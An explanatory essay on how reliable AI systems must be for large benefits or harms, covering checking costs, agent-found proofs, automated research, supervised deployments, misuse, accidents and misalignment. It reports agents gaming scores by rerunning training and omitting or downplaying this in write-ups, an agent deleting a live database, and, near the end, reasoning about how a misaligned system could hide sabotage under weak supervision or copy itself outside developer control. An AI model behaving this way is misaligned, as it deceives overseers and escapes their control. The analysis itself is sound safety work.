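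The test would be hard to pass today. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of general capability. Ng would welcome such failures, because he thinks exaggerated claims about AGI mislead students and executives and could feed an investment bubble.

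A pass would still be a small sample, and the longer each task takes, the less a given number of days can show about how often the candidate completes it. A candidate that handles 180 calls over three days without a mistake has shown that it fails on fewer than about 1.7% of calls like those, if the calls are independent. A candidate that spends the three days successfully completing one project has passed only one trial, which leaves the upper limit on its failure rate at 95%. Completing ten such projects in a row would take a month and lower the limit only to 26%.

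Ng doesn't specify how many jobs, judges or attempts a pass requires, so a developer could keep entering an AI until it passed. He also doesn't say how many people the AI has to match. If it is compared with only one skilled operator, it could pass because that person had a bad week, which wouldn't show much about the AI.

The feedback is a more basic problem. It makes the test resemble how people start a new job, but an agent that does well because a supervisor corrects it every afternoon has not shown that it can work alone. Judges could fix this by giving feedback only during training and then having the candidate work without it. They would also have to inspect the records afterwards instead of relying on the candidate's own report.

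Irreversible actions would be harder to test. Few companies would give a candidate that might fail access to their live customer database, so judges would probably use a copy or invented customers. An agent that notices this may behave more carefully than it would at work. Testing with real customers would provide better evidence, but the judges would have to step in before a serious mistake took effect, which would mean supervising the agent again.

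Unlike a human candidate, a computer agent can be copied, so its developer could have 300 copies take the test in the same three days. If all 300 succeeded at different jobs, the upper limit on the failure rate for jobs of that kind would be about 1%. Somebody would have to design, supervise and mark 300 three-day jobs. Setting the same job 300 times would take much less work, but it would show only how consistently the agent does that job.

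## How much reliability large benefits and serious harm require

Turing tests provide little evidence of how reliably a system works, but that matters only if AI must be reliable to have very large effects, which is true of only some benefits and harms. The reliability a task requires depends on how much effort it takes to check a result, how much harm an undetected error does, and whether anyone can undo it.

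### A system that is right nine times in ten

Suppose a person does a certain task for $50 and always gets it right. An AI system costs $1 an attempt and is right 90% of the time. If nobody checks its work and each error costs L dollars, the average cost per task is

1 + 0.1 × L.

Alternatively, someone checks every result for c dollars and passes the rejected ones to the person. The average cost is then about

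1 + c + 0.1 × 50 = 6 + c,

plus the cost of any errors that slip past the check. The table assumes that the check misses one error in 1,000.

| Situation | Cost of a check | Cost of an uncaught error | AI unchecked | AI checked | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking is cheap | $1 | $1,000 | $101 | $7 | $50 |
| Checking is dear | $45 | $1,000 | $101 | $51 | $50 |
| One error is ruinous | $1 | $10 million | about $1 million | about $1,007 | $50 |

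The system is equally reliable in every row. It cuts the cost of the task by 86% when checking is cheap, but saves nothing when checking takes nearly as much work as the task itself. When one error is ruinous, even a cheap and accurate check isn't enough, because an error still gets through in one task out of 10,000, at an average cost of $1,000 per task. The system would then be worth using only if the check missed fewer than one error in 23,000. When a system's work is checked, much of the reliability required has to come from the check.

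Without a check, the system beats the person only if its failure rate is below 49/L, where L is the cost of an error in dollars. That limit is 49% if an error costs $100, 4.9% if it costs $1,000, and about one in 200,000 if it costs $10 million.

Errors cost less when they can be undone. If customers always notice the $1,000 error in time and the company can reverse it for $30, the unchecked system costs $4 per task, which makes repairing errors cheaper than checking for them.

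The example favors the person by assuming they never make a mistake. If the person gets 2% of tasks wrong and each mistake costs $1,000, doing a task by hand costs an average of $70. The AI system with the expensive check then costs about $53 per task, including the person's mistakes on the tasks the system got wrong, so it becomes the better choice.

Average costs are also a poor guide for tasks where a single error would end the business. If a system succeeds at 90% of these tasks and no one checks its work, the company has less than an even chance of surviving seven of them. To have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000, it needs a system that fails about once in 100,000 tasks.

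### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In mathematics, unreliable attempts can still lead to major results when a machine checks the work. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the standard equations for a moving fluid can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

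An internal model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, worked on the problem as groups of agents that could message each other. OpenAI gave the groups different versions of the question, so some tried to prove that the equations always behave and others that they can break down. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step, and to verify it. Quanta Magazine reports that this check gives mathematicians confidence in the result.

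The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. Nearly all of them could have been useless without affecting the outcome, because only one proof had to be right and Lean could verify it. If 10,000 independent attempts had each had a 1 in 3,000 chance of producing a proof, the chance of getting at least one would have been 96%. A high pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is enough when the checker almost never accepts a wrong answer.

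The failed attempts still cost money. OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents produced about 300 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write, across all the problems OpenAI tried. Willison calculates that these would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same prices, the 130 billion tokens spent on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. That is little for solving one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but far too much for most office work.

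People directed the work of the 10,000 agents, though they didn't have to check the reasoning line by line. After about 100 agents had solved a related problem, the Euler equations, in roughly 50 hours, OpenAI's researchers judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents to it from other problems. They also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others, so the agents' attempts weren't independent. More attempts help only if each has some chance of success, which copies of ELIZA would not have had.

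The case still refutes the general claim that AI needs dependable unsupervised performance to achieve something very important. How broad the exception is depends on how much valuable work can be checked as well as Lean checks proofs. Even in mathematics, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. A program's tests catch only the errors they were written to detect, and a new drug needs years of trials in people, however quickly the agents can propose candidates.

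### Research that takes days to check

Many forecasts of very rapid progress assume that AI will soon do AI research. Some of that research has a clear score to improve, and agents do well at it. For much of the rest, no program can measure how good the work is.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that comes close to the boundary. Epoch asked agents to invent a new way of training a language model, giving each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. It compared the results with a recent human invention that the agents hadn't seen, in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes.

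GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up left them out. Epoch's researchers therefore had to check every result themselves.

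In the Navier–Stokes project, more attempts raised the chance of finding a correct proof, because a false proof can't pass Lean's check by luck. The score in Epoch's experiment depended partly on luck, so repeated attempts made a false success more likely.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also failed to solve the task fully, even though their training data probably included the human method. Astra got the highest score by basing its method on the human one, without acknowledging that it had done so.

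Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a much more expensive check. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. Researchers who had spent months on the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as if for the conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

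The two agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but failed at judging what was worth doing. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both tested promising ideas on small, artificial datasets, dropped them too early and presented the failures as findings. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

A cheap automatic reviewer would change the economics of this kind of work, and the agents had several. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the problems human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. The stricter reviewer was right to reject both papers, but a reviewer that rejected everything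 would have done the same, so these two cases don't show whether it would recognise a good paper.

Human conference reviewers are not a dependable check either. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge some of the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on roughly one paper in four, and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected around half of the accepted papers. A developer could submit a hundred AI-written papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

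Two papers are a tiny sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and newer models have since come out. In a repeat of one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol with different software failed in much the same way. Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, so dishonest write-ups are not inevitable.

In both studies the agents lacked the ability to do the work, so greater consistency alone wouldn't have helped. Checking will matter more once agents can produce a good paper on one attempt in ten, because someone will then have to spend days on each of ten papers to find the good one.

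### Supervised work and the pace of change

Most paid work is harder to check than a Lean proof and easier to check than original research. People disagree about how quickly AI will change paid work.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the change to take decades. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity, which made factories much more productive only after owners had redesigned the buildings and the work. They argue that before a better model can transform an industry, companies have to build useful products with it, and then people and institutions have to change their habits, which happens most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems.

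Both men also worked on the Kirgis study and on Rabanser and colleagues' measurements of reliability. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in their newsletter, argues that the benchmarks behind much of the excitement about automated research cover only "narrow, verifiable tasks".

Others expect rapid change well before AI can work alone. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of his newsletter Import AI, that AI already automates a major part of AI research, mainly writing and checking code, and so speeds up everyone who does it. On this view, a company can gain a great deal from an agent without trusting it with a whole project.

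Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, an AI system does it correctly 90% of the time, and the person checks every result and redoes the failures.

| Time to check a result | Success rate | Person's time per job | Jobs done per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 2 hours | 5 times as many |
| 5 hours | 90% | 6 hours | 1.7 times as many |
| 5 hours | 100% | 5 hours | twice as many |

If checks take five hours, making the system perfect raises output only from 1.7 times to twice the old level. Cutting the check to one hour instead raises output to five times the old level. Perfect reliability would be worth far more if the person could stop checking, but that requires evidence that the system is perfect, which is very hard to get.

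A fivefold gain across most office work would be transformative even if no AI system worked unsupervised. But the gain applies only to the part of a job that AI can do. If that part takes up half of a person's working time, output rises to 1.7 times its old level, because the other half takes as long as before. This is one reason to expect Narayanan and Kapoor to be right about many occupations, at least until employers reorganise the work around the part that AI speeds up.

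Having to check AI output already seems to bother users. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people around the world, in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of verifying what it produces.

Supervised use of AI may change AI research fastest, because AI researchers can quickly reorganise their own work. METR (2026) concluded in June that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate" leading-edge research projects lasting several weeks. Yet METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research by 15 July. If both findings are right, warning signs can appear well before AI is reliable enough to do the research alone.

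### How organisations limit agents

Companies that use agents mostly restrict what the agents may do without approval. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) gives several examples, most of them reported by the companies or their suppliers. At Duke Energy, agents run simulations for planning the electricity grid, but engineers check the output and decide what to do. At DBS Bank, 70 to 80 specialised agents work in a chain to help prepare a credit memo, and people are responsible for the final analysis. If each of 75 agents made a mistake in one memo out of 100 and no other agent caught it, just over half of the memos would contain a mistake, so the final review is essential.

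The ride-hailing company Lyft sends cases involving fraud or safety to human staff. It doesn't script every step its AI agents take, because rigid scripts can stop them from handling situations nobody foresaw. Lorica concludes that companies should limit an agent's authority rather than its reasoning. In terms of the cost example, Lyft gives its agents the cases where an error would do less harm.

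Some companies seem to have become more cautious in 2026. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey on letting agents change live systems based on automated tests alone. In August, 56% of organisations that use autonomous agents allowed this or were building towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

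The shift is large for one month, and the two surveys drew on separate groups of volunteers (140 people in August), so some of it may come from who answered. But the respondents had reason to be careful. Of those whose organisations test AI features before release, 61% said at least one feature had passed the tests and then failed customers in the previous year.

In October 2026, Utah began a medical pilot that links supervision to evidence unusually explicitly. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the start-up Nolla Health uses AI to examine photos of a patient's face and prescribe treatment for mild to moderate acne. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. For roughly the next 500, physicians review prescriptions after the AI has issued them, though Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah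 approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that this stage ends at the 500th patient. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample.

By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without an error would show that the error rate is probably below 3%, and 600 would lower that limit to 0.5%. Nolla's medical adviser says the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Even so, a reaction that harms one patient in 10,000 would have only about a 6% chance of appearing among the first 600.

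These standards are modest for medicine, but they suit the task. The AI prescribes only creams and other treatments for the skin, and refers anything else to clinicians. A poor choice of acne cream usually does little harm, and patients can report problems at weekly check-ins so that a clinician can change the treatment. Reviewing prescriptions after patients receive them would make much less sense if a single wrong dose could kill.

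The company also bears some of the cost of its errors. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Utah's twelve-month contract with Nolla, bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. Nolla is also considering prescribing birth control. Some contraceptive pills can cause dangerous blood clots in a small number of women, so 600 good acne prescriptions wouldn't indicate whether the AI could prescribe birth control safely.

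### Misuse

Serious harm from AI could come from misuse, accidents, or misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The claim that AI must work dependably without supervision to be dangerous fits misaligned systems best. It is wrong for much misuse, and nearly the opposite is true for accidents, because unreliability can cause them.

A criminal can often tolerate a high failure rate. If an AI system has a 1% chance of breaking into a computer network on each attempt, about 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. The attacker can also easily tell when a break-in has worked.

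If each failed attempt carries a 5% chance that someone detects and stops the attacker, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 17%. Defenders can therefore greatly reduce the risk by noticing failures, even if they can't block every attack.

Checking a model's instructions is much harder for someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Nobody can tell whether the instructions work by reading them, and each trial takes materials and time and risks exposing or infecting the person who runs it. A novice with unreliable instructions may give up after a few failures. An expert who can spot the errors can make use of less reliable help, so the same model could be more useful to the people who are already most dangerous.

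OpenAI guards against misuse in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry even in models that it doesn't expect to do much research on their own. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as having "High" capability in both areas, which triggers extra safeguards. None of the three reached "High" for AI self-improvement.

### Accidents

In an accident, an AI system's unreliability causes the harm. One bad decision was enough for Replit's agent to delete Jason Lemkin's database, because it had permission to change live data.

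People seldom give much authority to a system that often fails, so a moderately reliable system can cause more harm than an unreliable one. Suppose a system makes an error in 10% of tasks, and its users check everything and catch 99% of the errors. One task in 1,000 then goes wrong. A new version makes an error in only 1% of tasks, and its users stop checking. Now one task in 100 goes wrong, ten times as many as before, even though the system makes a tenth as many errors.

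Passing a Turing test could contribute to accidents, because users may trust a system that talks like a competent colleague more than its record at the task justifies, and give it work that nobody checks.

Narayanan and Kapoor think companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent accidents, and that regulation covers what the market misses. This is most convincing when the company that deploys a system pays for the system's mistakes, as the Utah agreement tries to ensure, and less so when the harm falls on strangers or nobody can trace it to a particular system.

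### Misaligned systems

Some dangers do seem to require great reliability. A misaligned system that tried to take power, or to secretly sabotage its developer's work, would probably have to act against people's interests many times and conceal it each time. If each of 1,000 tasks carried an independent 0.1% chance of exposure, the system would have only a 37% chance of staying hidden.

Karnofsky has debated a critic who thinks such reliability is a long way off. The critic pointed out that engineers can often make a system more reliable without much extra work. If an algorithm gives the right answer two times out of three and its errors are independent, they can run it many times and take the most common answer. The error rate falls exponentially with the number of runs, so each tenfold cut takes about the same number of extra runs.

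Neural networks have improved much more slowly. With k times as much computation, their error rate falls roughly in proportion to

k^(−α),

where α is less than 1. If α were 0.5, every tenfold cut in errors would take 100 times as much computation. The critic therefore expected AI to do things 10 or 100 times more impressive than today's before it could do today's tasks with 99.9% reliability.

Karnofsky replied that people are unreliable too, yet some work undercover or carry out coups successfully. They take more care when the stakes are high, consult each other, and follow simple rules, such as being nice unless hostile action would clearly work. They also don't have to be perfect, because most odd behaviour has an innocent explanation. An AI system might learn to judge when its own reasoning was shaky and put in more effort, while its developers attributed a series of small, strange incidents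 to bugs. The critic answered that the extra effort might be visible, and that it could make the system worse at its assigned work.

Karnofsky's point about ambiguity lowers the reliability that concealment requires, because a slip exposes a system only if somebody notices it, understands it and acts on it. If just one slip in 100 leads to action, a system that slips in 0.1% of tasks has a 99% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without being exposed. A misaligned system may therefore fail often and still stay hidden when supervision is poor. Good supervision would require it to be more reliable.

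Some harmful actions also need to succeed only once. One example is a system copying itself to computers outside its developer's control, which thousands of instances might each get a chance to try. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses irreversible threats separately from most reversible ones. Escaping would not by itself give a system power over anyone, and whatever it did next would again require sustained, competent action.

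Anthropic's argument that the risk is low starts with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This claim is partly about reliability, since a model that often makes revealing mistakes can't do harmful work in secret for long.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's assessment of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had indeed been low in July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

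The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. If METR's reasoning is right, the main protection against a misaligned system in mid-2026 was that it would not have been capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that protection weakens as models become more capable.
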